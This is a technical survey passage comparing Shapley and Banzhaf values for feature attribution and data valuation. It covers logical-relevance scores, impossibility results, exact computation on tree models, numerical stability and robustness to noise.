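Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, propose treating an explanation like a vote. A set of known features "wins" if it guarantees the prediction, and a feature's importance depends on how often it turns a losing set into a winning one. The value function is then

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

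The same paper covers several voting indices for this purpose, including Shapley's and Banzhaf's. An irrelevant feature never turns a losing set into a winning one, so it always scores zero. A relevant feature does so at least once, when it completes an abductive explanation. It never turns a winning set into a losing one, because fixing more features cannot break a guarantee, so its contributions cannot cancel out. Both indices give every coalition some weight, so every relevant feature gets a positive score.

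The repair therefore works equally well with Shapley or Banzhaf weights. In the four-feature classifier, the winning sets are those that contain features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 4. Feature 2 completes a winning set when added to six of the eight subsets of the other features, and features 1 and 4 each do so for two of eight. Feature 2 therefore has a Banzhaf value of 0.75 and features 1 and 4 have 0.25 each. The Shapley values are 0.667 for feature 2 and 0.167 each for features 1 and 4. Feature 3 scores zero on both measures.

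The drawback is computing time. For some logic circuits, exact Shapley values under the usual value function are quick to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features would settle that question. Such a score therefore can't have a fast algorithm for these circuits unless P = NP.

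Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this by checking the guarantee only against a sample of cases. If no case in the sample matches the applicant on S and has a different prediction, S counts as sufficient. They compared the resulting Shapley scores with the SHAP software's on 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images of handwritten digits, giving both methods the same samples. They found essentially no correlation between the rankings of the top features. This shows how much the rankings depend on the value function, but not which ranking is better, because nobody had an independent answer for these models. A small sample can also make it too easy for S to count as sufficient. For example, if nobody else in the sample has an income close to the applicant's, income alone is sufficient.

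### A pair of scores from both rules

A value function that is only 0 or 1 gives all insufficient feature sets the same value, although some come closer to guaranteeing the prediction than others. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, from August 2025, gives partial credit. A contrastive explanation's counterexamples are the inputs that differ from the original in exactly its features and get a different prediction. Fixing any one of those features rules out all of that explanation's counterexamples. The new value of a feature set S is the number of counterexamples that fixing S rules out, divided by the number of contrastive explanations.

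In the four-feature classifier, the contrastive explanations {2} and {1, 4} each have one counterexample. Fixing feature 2 alone rules out the first counterexample, so the value of the set {2} rises from 0 under the all-or-nothing function to 0.5. Feature 2 then scores 0.5, features 1 and 4 score 0.25 each, and feature 3 scores 0. The Shapley and Banzhaf scores are equal because no contrastive explanation contains more than two features.

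With larger explanations, the Shapley and Banzhaf versions can rank features differently. Suppose feature A belongs to a two-feature contrastive explanation with one counterexample, and feature B belongs to a four-feature one with three counterexamples. Before the scores are divided by the number of explanations, A scores 1/2 in both versions, while B scores 3/4 in the Shapley version and 3/8 in the Banzhaf version.

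Both versions give interchangeable features the same score, add across value functions, and give a nonzero score to every relevant feature and no others. Both also satisfy a monotonicity property, under which feature i scores no higher than feature j if every contrastive explanation containing i also contains j. Of the listed properties, they differ only on efficiency, which only the Shapley version satisfies.

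The experiments compared the top five features under each score, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1. On a recidivism dataset, the Shapley and Banzhaf versions often had an overlap of 1, whereas their overlap with SHAP varied widely from case to case. As with the sufficiency scores, the value function affected the ranking much more than the weights did. Still, for one person in the data, SHAP and the Banzhaf version ranked the same four features highest, including age and priors, although in a different order. "Months served" scored almost zero under SHAP but not under the Banzhaf version.

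The new scores were much faster to compute than SHAP on single decision trees, partly because the researchers had to use a slow version of SHAP to handle the trees' format. On a boosted-tree model of vehicle data, the new scores took hundreds of thousands of times as long as SHAP.

### Is logical relevance the right standard?

A defender of the usual value function can reply that feature 3's score in the four-feature classifier is correct. Someone who knows nothing about the input should expect an output of 0.375, and 0.5 after learning that x₃ = 1. Feature 3 therefore has informational importance, even though it moves the expectation away from the actual output of 0. On this view, the score would be wrong only if it were meant to measure whether feature 3 helps to guarantee the prediction.

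Feature 4's score of zero is a correct average, but it is harder to defend because anyone who reads it as "no effect" will be wrong in half of the contexts. Its effects cancel out in the average but are visible in scores for pairs of features. The Banzhaf interaction index is 0.19 for features 1 and 4 and −0.19 for features 2 and 4.

Logical relevance also has weaknesses. A feature counts as relevant even if it affects the prediction in only one combination out of a million, and that combination may never occur. The repaired scores show how often a feature matters to a guarantee, but a guarantee that covers every conceivable input may be far stricter than a user needs. Such a guarantee is useful for certifying that a decision could not have depended on a protected characteristic, but the average is more useful for learning what usually changes a model's output.

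### Predicting the effect of a small change

Bank customers often also want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that a broad class of scores can't reliably show this.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, or efficient, if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline cases. Linear has a narrower meaning here than in the semivalue axioms, requiring only that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

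Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the model's output rises or falls as income increases slightly. The user's sensitivity is the chance of detecting one of these behaviors when it is present, and the specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the other is present. Both are worst cases over all the models that someone might have to explain. The theorem states that

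specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already achieves equality, so in this worst-case sense the scores are no better than guessing.

A feature can have Shapley and Banzhaf values of zero in two models even though a small increase in it raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. Suppose income is the only feature, scaled so that the applicant's income is 0 and the baseline income is 1. In the first model, the output rises from 0 to 0.1 as income goes from 0 to 0.1, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at an income of 1. The second model is its mirror image, with the output falling to −0.1 before it returns to 0. In both models, the output at the applicant's income equals the output at the baseline, so both values are zero.

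Bilodeau and colleagues prove this more generally. They start with any behavior near the applicant and any score, then extend the function outside that neighborhood as a straight line, with its slope set so that the average over the baseline cases gives the chosen score. Two models with opposite local behavior can therefore have identical scores. The construction needs a class of models flexible enough to contain such functions, which rules out linear models but usually not neural networks.

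### The proof also covers the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value isn't complete when there are three or more features, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to it. The proof does. The models it constructs have the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The proof uses linearity to treat each feature separately, then uses completeness only for the one-feature functions, where it requires feature j to score fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the baseline average of fⱼ. In an additive model, feature j contributes that amount whichever other features are known, provided that unknown features come from a fixed baseline or the marginal expectation. The Banzhaf value and every other semivalue, including leave-one-out, therefore satisfy linearity and completeness wherever the proof needs them.

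Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Completeness requires the scores to add up to a total that has little to do with local behavior, and the comparison with a baseline makes the scores depend on how the model behaves far from the applicant. Dropping completeness doesn't solve the problem, because the argument also applies to scores that don't add up, and comparison with a distant baseline is enough to cause the failure. The proof doesn't directly cover the conditional expectation when features are correlated, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result.

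They also tested trained neural networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each feature's score to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it, considering only changes of up to a tenth of the feature's range in either direction. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based on the model's behavior near the input, such as its gradient, did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments didn't include Banzhaf scores.

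The most important reply is that Shapley and Banzhaf values measure the difference between knowing a feature and not knowing it, rather than the effect of small changes to it. In the one-feature example, a score of zero correctly predicts that replacing the applicant's income with the baseline income will leave the output unchanged. The theorem doesn't show that the scores fail at this task, and for the additive models in its proof they are exactly right. The theorem also requires features with a range of values, so that a baseline can lie beyond the small change of interest, which excludes features that are simply present or absent.

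This reply defends the scores, but it doesn't justify the common practice of treating a score near zero as proof that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and co-authors interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. A near-zero Shapley or Banzhaf value can't establish that, because opposite effects may have canceled.

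At least for SHAP, the poor results on trained networks weaken another possible reply, that a worst case over all flexible models tells us little about typical ones. A calculation for a family of very simple one-feature models also weakens it, because the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the local effect at least a quarter of the time. With only one feature, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, so it has the same errors.

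For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. In one of their examples, the question is whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives.

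## Exact comparisons on decision-tree models

Small constructed classifiers show how Shapley and Banzhaf values can go wrong, but not how often the two disagree on models trained on real data. Decision trees suit this comparison because a computer can calculate both values exactly instead of estimating them from a sample of coalitions. Apart from rounding errors, any difference between the scores must come from the different weights the two values give to coalitions.

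A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, and returns the number stored at the leaf where the tests end. Its depth is the largest number of tests on any path. Boosted models, which are popular for tabular data, add up the outputs of many shallow trees.

### Rankings on eight models

Karczmarz and colleagues made the main direct comparison. They used four datasets: Boston house prices (506 rows, 13 columns), the American health survey NHANES (8,023 rows, 79 columns), potential health insurance customers (304,887 rows, 14 columns) and flight delays (1,543,718 rows, 647 columns). They trained two models on each dataset, a boosted model of 100 or 250 trees and a single, deeper tree. They did little tuning because they wanted to compare explanations rather than predict well.

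The value function comes from TreeSHAP, the standard method for calculating Shapley values on trees. To find v(S), the program walks down the tree, following the applicant's answer wherever a question is about a known feature. If the feature is unknown, the program takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. The result equals the marginal expectation if the features are independent.

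The measure of disagreement is the smallest number of swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other, where a swap can exchange any two features. The table gives the average over all cases. The Boston and insurance data have too few features for a top 20.

| Model | Depth limit | Swaps, top 3 | Swaps, top 10 | Swaps, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES, boosted | 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Insurance, boosted | 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | – |
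| Boston, boosted | 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 | – |
| Flights, boosted | 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 8.63 |
| Boston, single tree | 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 | – |
| NHANES, single tree | 40 | 0.33 | 4.33 | 11.62 |
| Insurance, single tree | 60 | 1.10 | 6.79 | – |
| Flights, single tree | 100 | 0.84 | 6.39 | 14.11 |

An average of 0.02 swaps means that the top three features matched, in order, in at least 98% of cases. Sankowski, one of the co-authors, gives the same percentage in the slides *Can algorithmics be useful in machine learning*. The much higher average of 6.79 swaps is hardly better than chance, since undoing a random shuffle of ten features takes 7.1 swaps on average.

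The swap count is a crude measure. If the tenth feature moves to first place and the other nine each drop one place, restoring the order takes nine swaps. If the first and tenth features trade places, restoring the order takes only one, although a reader would probably find that change more misleading.

Shapley and Banzhaf values agreed better when averaged over a whole dataset. Karczmarz and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each feature's scores and ranked the features by the result. On three of the four boosted models, the two rankings matched for the top 20 features, or for all features if there were fewer than 20. The rankings differed slightly for the flight model and majorly for the single insurance tree.

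The published version of the study is more cautious than the 2021 preprint. According to the preprint's abstract, the two rules provide "essentially the same explanations". In *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value*, Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues (2022) limit this claim to average importance scores and call the attributions "similar". The change is justified. Sankowski reports that the average gap between a top feature's two scores was below 5% on the smaller models but up to 20% on the larger ones. The root-mean-square gap, which gives more weight to large differences, reached 50% on the large model, so some individual explanations must have differed much more than the average suggests.

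### Why deeper trees bring more disagreement

The value function has a simple form on a tree. Each leaf contributes its stored number times a weight, and the weight is a product with one factor for each feature on the path to that leaf:

- If the feature is known, the factor is 1 when the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and 0 when it doesn't.
- If the feature is unknown, the factor is the share of training cases that took the path's branch, multiplied over all the questions about that feature.

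Features that aren't on the path don't affect the weight. So only features that occur together on some path can interact in v. A tree of depth D therefore has no interactions among more than D features, and adding up many such trees doesn't change this limit.

Shapley and Banzhaf scores differ only when three or more features interact, so they are identical on any model built from trees of depth two. Deeper trees allow larger interactions, and the ratio between the two rules' weights grows with the number of interacting features.

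The results fit this explanation. On each of the four datasets, the deeper single tree produced more swaps than the boosted model. Among the boosted models, the average number of swaps in the top ten was 0.34 and 0.73 for the two models of depth four, 1.05 at depth six, and 3.08 at depth ten. But the flight model also has by far the most features. Karczmarz and colleagues point out that with many features the individual scores are small, so slight differences can reorder them.

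The figures for the deepest trees are also unreliable because they depend on Shapley values from the SHAP software. On the insurance tree, which had a depth limit of 60, two implementations of the same Shapley calculation gave very different scores for some cases. Karczmarz and colleagues had hypothesized that Shapley and Banzhaf values would rank features identically on tree models, and they suggest that numerical errors may explain the apparent exceptions. But the hypothesis is false as stated, because the earlier example 0.35 x₁ + 1.2 x₂x₃x₄ is easy to write as two small trees and its rankings differ without any rounding error. These figures don't show how much of the disagreement on the deepest trees is real.

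### When the weights cancel out

Karczmarz and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions the average importance of a feature is the same for every weighting. Suppose that every feature is 0 or 1, that all combinations are equally common, and that raising feature i from 0 to 1 either never lowers the output or never raises it. Unknown features are filled in by the marginal expectation. Take the absolute value of feature i's score for each case and average over all cases. The result is

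½ × the average of |f(x) − f(x with feature i flipped)|

This formula doesn't contain the weights a rule gives to coalitions, because every coalition S gives the same result when averaged over all applicants. While feature i is unknown, half of the filled-in cases have the applicant's value for it and half have the opposite value. Making it known therefore changes v by half the average effect of flipping it, over all cases that match the applicant on S and on feature i. Those effects all have the same sign, so one can take absolute values before averaging instead of after. Averaging over all applicants then counts every case equally often, whatever S is.

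Feature 2 in the four-feature example shows that individual scores can differ even when their averages agree. The size of its score, given in the table, depends on the values of features 3 and 4.

| Values of features 3 and 4 | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Both are 1 | 0.35 | 0.3375 |
| Only feature 3 is 1 | 0.1 | 0.1125 |
| Only feature 4 is 1 | 0.1 | 0.1125 |
| Both are 0 | 0.05 | 0.0375 |
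| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Real data break all the conditions, but the features don't have to be evenly split. If they are independent and a share q of cases has the value 1 for feature i, the same argument works with 2q(1 − q) in place of ½. Independence matters more, because when features are correlated, the filled-in cases follow a different distribution for each S. In the flight data, each airport of origin has its own column, so no flight can have a 1 in two of them, and most combinations of values never occur.

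Many features also take more than two values, and in trees the same change often raises the output for some cases and lowers it for others. If a model returns the parity of three fair coin tosses, each toss has an average importance of 1/6 under Shapley's rule and 1/8 under Banzhaf's. The theorem helps explain why the rules can agree on dataset-wide averages while ranking features differently for individual cases, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on any of the eight models.

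### Why equal weights are faster to compute

For a model with n features and T trees, each with at most L leaves and depth at most D, the original TreeSHAP method takes time proportional to TLD² + n. Karczmarz and colleagues calculate all the Banzhaf values in time proportional to TL + n. No method can do better, because just reading the trees and writing the scores takes that long.

Consider a leaf that stores the number 10 and lies behind three questions, about income, age and debts. The applicant's answers all lead to the leaf. Of the training cases that reached each question, a share of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 took the branch towards it. Making income known raises its factor from 0.5 to 1, so this leaf adds

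10 × (1 − 0.5) × the average product of the factors for age and debts

to income's score. Under Banzhaf's rule, age and debts are each known with probability 1/2, independently of each other. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, (1 + 0.4)/2 × (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.42, and the leaf adds 2.1. The program needs to carry only one number down the tree and multiply it by one more average at each new feature.

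Shapley's rule has no such shortcut, because whether age is known affects the probability that debts are known. The program has to keep a list with one number for each possible count of known features. Here the average product is 0.08 with neither age nor debts known, 0.3 with one known and 1 with both known. Shapley's rule weights these three averages equally, which gives 0.46, so the leaf adds 2.3. At depth D the list has up to D + 1 entries, and each step down the tree changes all of them.

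The program does most of its work at the leaves. To score income, it removes income's own factor from the running total, and it does the same for every other feature on the path. Each leaf therefore needs up to D removals. Under Shapley's rule, each removal changes up to D entries, which gives the D². Under Banzhaf's rule, each removal is a single division, which reduces the D² to D.

Grouping leaves removes the remaining factor of D. All the leaves that share the same last question about income, and lie on the same side of it, have the same income factor. The program can add up their totals on its way back up the tree and divide once for the whole group. There are about twice as many nodes as leaves, and each node needs a fixed amount of work, so the time per tree is proportional to L. The same grouping reduces the time for Shapley values from TLD² to TLD.

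Karczmarz and colleagues found that the Banzhaf program ran much faster than the SHAP software on big models. On the single flight tree, the Banzhaf program took 14 minutes and the SHAP software took 5 hours and 9 minutes. On the boosted flight model, they took 13 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, respectively. Both took about 0.4 seconds on the single Boston tree. The researchers' own faster Shapley method gave no speedup on the deep single flight tree, where it took 5 hours and 23 minutes.

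### Why the Shapley calculations lost accuracy

To measure the errors, Karczmarz and colleagues built trees for which the correct scores are known. Only the first question in each tree affects the output, which is 0 on one side and 777 on the other, so every other feature should score exactly zero. The errors in the Shapley values grew exponentially with depth and made the scores useless beyond a depth of about 50. The errors in the Banzhaf values were negligible.

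The cause is the removal step. In the example with income, age and debts, leave out Shapley's weights and simply add up the leaf's products for each count of known features. The list is then 0.04, 0.38, 1.1 and 1. To remove income, whose factors are 0.5 when unknown and 1 when known, the program works through the list:

- 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08
- (0.38 − 0.08) / 0.5 = 0.6
- (1.1 − 0.6) / 0.5 = 1

Each step subtracts the previous result and divides by 0.5, which doubles any error in that result. Computers normally keep about 16 digits, and fifty doublings would turn an error in the last digit into an error in the first. Shapley's weights change the exact factors, but the error still compounds. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers increases the relative error further, because the correct leading digits cancel and leave mostly error.

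Under Banzhaf's rule, removing income means dividing by its average factor, 0.75, which barely affects the relative error. Sankowski bounds this error by (1 + ε)^(cD) − 1, where D is the tree's depth, c is a constant, and ε is the relative error of a single operation, about 10⁻¹⁶. The bound is tiny even at a depth of 100.

Sankowski also mentions a much slower Shapley method that avoids subtraction and was about as accurate as the Banzhaf program in experiments. The errors therefore came from the fast calculation methods, not from the Shapley value itself.

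### Later algorithms

Researchers have since removed the accuracy advantage of Banzhaf values, but only part of their speed advantage. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) computes exact Shapley values faster than TreeSHAP, using the same amount of memory. Its running time for each tree is proportional to LD, like that of the faster Shapley method by Karczmarz and colleagues.

Both of these methods are numerically unstable. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) traced the problem to steps that amount to solving badly conditioned equations, in which small rounding errors cause large errors in the solution. At a depth of 20, the condition numbers, which bound how much such errors can grow, exceeded 100,000.

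Their own method, TreeGrad-Shap, calculates the Shapley value as the average of the binomial semivalues e(p) over all p from 0 to 1. A binomial semivalue is as easy to calculate as the Banzhaf value, because each of the other features is again known independently. On a tree of depth D, e(p) is a polynomial in p of degree at most D − 1, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, can average it exactly from its values at about D/2 well-chosen points. Two points are enough for the leaf in the example. Income's score from that leaf is 0.97 at p = 0.21 and 3.63 at p = 0.79, and the average is 2.3, the Shapley value.

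This method also takes time proportional to LD, but it avoids the unstable removal step. Li and colleagues found that Linear TreeShap's error could be up to 10¹⁵ times as large as this method's. A stable Shapley calculation now takes about D/2 passes through the tree, compared with one for Banzhaf values. That is two to five passes for the boosted models in the comparison and about fifty for the deepest single tree. Repeating the 2021 comparison with this method would show how much of the disagreement on deep trees was due to rounding error.

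The difference in speed matters even less for CatBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Its trees apply the same test at every node of a given level, so a tree of depth eight uses at most eight features. Filom derives explicit formulas for both Shapley and Banzhaf values on such trees in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*. A program can calculate the scores for every leaf in advance and then look them up. For a model with 1,000 trees, preparing the Shapley tables took 51 seconds without parallel processing, and explaining 100 cases then took 0.07 seconds.

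### One function, two trees

Filom also raises a problem with the value function behind TreeSHAP, which Karczmarz and colleagues used throughout. Two trees can return the same output for every input and still give different scores, because the value function depends on the order of a tree's splits. In Filom's two-feature example, the scores from two statistically similar trees rank the features in opposite orders.

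A simple example reproduces the effect. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with a high income and low debts. Half of applicants have a high income, half have low debts, and 40% have both. Two trees make identical decisions, but one tests income first and the other tests debts first. The scores for an approved applicant are as follows.

| | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that asks about income first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
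| Tree that asks about debts first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal expectation, either tree | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Income gets a high score on the first tree because, when only income is known, the program estimates an 80% chance of low debts, using high-income applicants only. When only debts are known, it uses the share of all applicants with a high income, which is 50%. Switching to Banzhaf's weights would not change the scores, since they equal Shapley's when there are only two features. Using the marginal expectation does help, because it depends only on the model's outputs and the data. The close agreement between the two rules on the boosted models therefore applies to the program's value function, and they might agree more or less under another.

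Even exactly calculated scores can be sensitive to small changes in the data. If 20 of the 60 training cases at a leaf defaulted, the leaf predicts a default risk of 1/3, but one more case would change this to 20/61 or 21/61. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep the tree's questions fixed and calculate how far each Shapley value could move if a few cases with unknown outcomes were added. They found that some individuals' scores were very fragile. The same method applies to Banzhaf values, because each is also a weighted sum of the leaf predictions.

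### Agreement and faithfulness

Zhu and colleagues repeat the claim that the two rules often rank features similarly, citing only the study by Karczmarz and colleagues. That study is good evidence for shallow boosted trees. An analyst who needs only the top three features of such a model can usually use either rule.

The study can't show that either ranking is faithful, because it compares the scores with each other, not with the effects of removing or changing features. Two rules that average the same contributions can be wrong in the same way, as when an irrelevant feature got all the credit in the two-feature model by Marques-Silva and colleagues. Close agreement on a tree model mainly indicates that interactions among three or more features are weak or cancel out, which isn't evidence in favor of either rule.

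Two members of the original team later worked on *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models* (Gajewski, Karczmarz et al., 2025), which gives a more direct test. It measures how well a ranking predicts the effect of random changes to the features, and this can be calculated exactly for regression models built from trees. A ranking built directly from this measure performed about as well as SHAP's.

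## Stability under noise and the cost of estimation

A program can calculate exact scores for a tree model because the tree shows which features can interact. For most other models, including neural networks, an exact calculation requires v(S) for every coalition. Twenty features have 2²⁰ coalitions, about a million, and the 79 features of the NHANES survey have about 6 × 10²³. Analysts therefore estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions, and different samples give different scores.

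The values v(S) can also contain errors. Under the marginal expectation, v(S) is an average over random cases. If the outputs for one coalition have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 100 cases is typically off by 0.02. The errors can be much larger when v(S) is the accuracy of a model retrained on S. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so retraining on the same data gives a different accuracy each time.

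### How much noise a ranking can survive

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) examines which semivalue gives the most stable ranking when v is noisy. The paper is about data valuation, which scores training examples instead of features, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Its theorem holds for any value function, so it also covers features.

For two features i and j, the gap between their scores is

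score of i − score of j = sum, over all coalitions T without i and j, of c(T) × [v(T, i) − v(T, j)]

where c(T) = λ(size of T) + λ(size of T + 1). These weights add up to one. Suppose that the difference in brackets averages at least τ at every coalition size, so that i is clearly ahead of j throughout. The safety margin is the smallest amount of noise that could reverse the ranking of any such pair. Wang and Jia measure the noise by squaring the errors in all 2ⁿ values, adding them up and taking the square root.

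An adversary trying to reverse the ranking with the least noise would concentrate the errors on the coalitions with the largest weights c(T). The noise needed, or margin, is proportional to τ divided by the square root of the sum of c(T)². Since the weights add up to one, this sum is smallest, and the margin largest, when all the weights are equal, as they are under Banzhaf. Banzhaf's margin is 2^(n/2 − 1) times that of leave-one-out, while Shapley's grows only roughly in proportion to n.

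| Number of features | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |
| 100 | 1 | 70 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

These ratios exaggerate the practical difference, because they assume the worst possible noise and exact calculation. Suppose there are 20 features and every v(S) has an independent random error of typical size σ. If the analyst uses all the million or so values, the gap between two scores has a typical error of 0.11σ under Shapley's rule and 0.003σ under Banzhaf's. But if the analyst estimates the Banzhaf values from 400 random coalitions, the noise alone gives that gap an error of about 0.14σ. Banzhaf's exponential advantage applies to exact scores, which few people have the computing power to calculate for a noisy v.

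### Experiments on training data

Wang and Jia scored images from CIFAR10 in five training runs that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the images' rankings between runs using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

The results were less one-sided when the scores were put to use. One experiment trained new models on 13 datasets, drawing high-scoring examples more often. Banzhaf scores gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 datasets, though often by a small margin. Another experiment flipped 10% of the labels and tested whether the flipped examples had the lowest scores. The Banzhaf value was the best of seven methods on only six datasets, and the Shapley value beat it on four. On a fraud dataset, Shapley scored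 0.65 and Banzhaf 0.47 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of flipped labels that were flagged with the share of flagged labels that had been flipped.

Useless extra data can disturb the scores too. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, studied a classifier that labels each new case by a vote among its five nearest training examples. They added a cluster of randomly labeled examples in one corner of the data. The added examples had Banzhaf values of zero and left the original examples' Banzhaf values unchanged, but the original examples' total Shapley value fell by more than 25%. Even a distant example gets a vote when the coalition has five or fewer members, and the Shapley value gives such small coalitions much more weight than the Banzhaf value does.

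### The best weighting depends on the noise

Equal weights are the safest choice for someone who knows nothing about the noise. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, show that another binomial semivalue can do better when the noise has a known pattern. In their model, the error in v(S) is a product of random factors, one for each training example. Let a be a factor's variance when its example is missing from S, b its variance when the example is included, and c the covariance between the two. The most stable semivalue, in the sense of having the least uncertainty in the worst case, is the binomial one with

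p = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c)

This gives p = 1/2 when a and b are equal, which makes the score the Banzhaf value. If missing examples add more noise than included ones, p is higher and the score gives more weight to large coalitions. For example, p is 0.75 when a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.

They then compared rankings across ten random seeds on 20 datasets. The p that gave the most consistent rankings ranged from 0 to 0.85, and the Banzhaf value came first on only one dataset. It was still more consistent than the Shapley value on all 20, often by a wide margin, with a consistency of 0.88 against 0.19 on a spam dataset. Some of this gap may come from the estimation methods. Both had a budget of 400,000 evaluations, usually for 1,000 examples. The Banzhaf method used every evaluation for every example, whereas the Shapley method gave each example only about 400 marginal contributions.

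### Choosing v to get the desired scores

Stable weights offer little protection against an analyst who can choose v to suit themselves. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that the analyst must define v even for coalitions that nobody would use in practice. For example, ordinary linear regression with 100 variables has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. The analyst could switch to another method for those coalitions or treat them as worthless. One software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default. Such choices leave the final model unchanged but can shift credit between the people who supplied the data. A dishonest analyst can search the defensible options for one that favors a particular supplier.

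Banzhaf's rule limits this trick because, with 1,000 records, coalitions of fewer than 100 carry practically none of its weight, compared with about 10% of Shapley's. But the analyst also has to decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives, and that decision affects coalitions of every size.

In feature attribution, someone could manipulate the scores in a similar way by choosing the baseline. In the earlier model f = x₁ × x₂, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) cut feature 1's score from 0.5 to zero under both rules. A bank that wanted to hide its use of a feature could look for a baseline that does this, and switching from Shapley's weights to Banzhaf's would not prevent it.

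### What carries over to features

A finished model usually returns the same output each time it receives the same input, so the randomness of training doesn't affect its feature scores. Using a limited sample of background cases still causes errors, but their size depends on which features are missing. The output for the complete input has no such error, and coalitions that lack only one or two unimportant features usually have small errors. If missing features are the main source of noise, Li and Yu's formula suggests a p above 1/2, although their model of the noise doesn't match this situation exactly.

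For features, it often matters more that scores stay similar when the applicant's data or the model changes slightly. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves limits on how far the scores can move. If the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, then moving the input by a distance Δ changes each v(S) by at most LΔ under a fixed baseline or the marginal expectation, and by at most (L + 2BM)Δ under the conditional expectation. Here B is the largest possible output, and M limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones.

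Let ε be the most that any v(S) can change. A marginal contribution is the difference between two values, so it changes by at most 2ε, and so does any average of contributions. The whole list of n scores, treated as a vector, therefore moves by at most

2√n × ε

This limit is the same for the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out. It also applies when the model changes, with ε as the largest difference between the two models' outputs. That maximum is taken over all inputs for a fixed baseline or the marginal expectation, but only over realistic inputs for the conditional expectation. The conditional version is therefore less stable when the input changes, but more stable when the model's outputs change only on unrealistic inputs.

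Lin and colleagues do find a difference between the methods when they measure the change in v as Wang and Jia do, by combining the errors in all the coalitions. With ten features, the scores move by at most 3.3 times the combined error for leave-one-out, 0.45 times for the Shapley value and 0.06 times for the Banzhaf value. Among efficient rules, the Shapley value is the most stable. But Lin and colleagues' limits for changes to the input or model don't use these figures, and depend instead on the largest change in any single v(S).

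The regression results give tighter limits for two of the rules. When each feature is known with probability p, the additive surrogate that best fits the change in v has slopes equal to the changes in e(p), and its variance is p(1 − p) times the sum of their squares. The best fit can't vary more than the function it approximates, so this variance is at most ε², and the vector of changes in e(p) has length at most ε/√(p(1 − p)). This limit is 2ε for the Banzhaf value, where p = 1/2, and averaging it over p from 0 to 1 gives πε for the Shapley value. Neither limit grows with the number of features n, whereas leave-one-out scores can move by the full 2√n × ε. With 100 features, the limits are 2ε for Banzhaf, 3.14ε for Shapley and 20ε for leave-one-out. Stability is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid leave-one-out than to prefer Banzhaf's weights to Shapley's.

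### Estimating Banzhaf values from a sample

The simplest estimator scores one feature at a time. It draws random coalitions of the other features, computes v with and without the feature, and averages the differences. Each evaluation contributes to only one feature's score, so with 14 features and 280 evaluations, each score averages ten differences.

Wang and Jia proposed reusing every evaluation for every feature. Their method draws coalitions by tossing a fair coin for each feature. A feature's score is the average v of the sampled coalitions that include it minus the average v of those that don't, the same difference that gave the slopes of the best additive surrogate. The same coalitions can be split by whether they include income to score income, or age to score age. With Shapley's shared coin, coalitions that include income also tend to include more of the other features, so a simple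 difference between the averages would be wrong.

Reuse adds error because, by chance, the two groups contain somewhat different sets of other features. Comparing the same coalition with and without income avoids this source of error. Which method is better depends on whether single features have small effects compared with the overall variation in v. In Wang and Jia's test with ten training examples, reuse was clearly more accurate.

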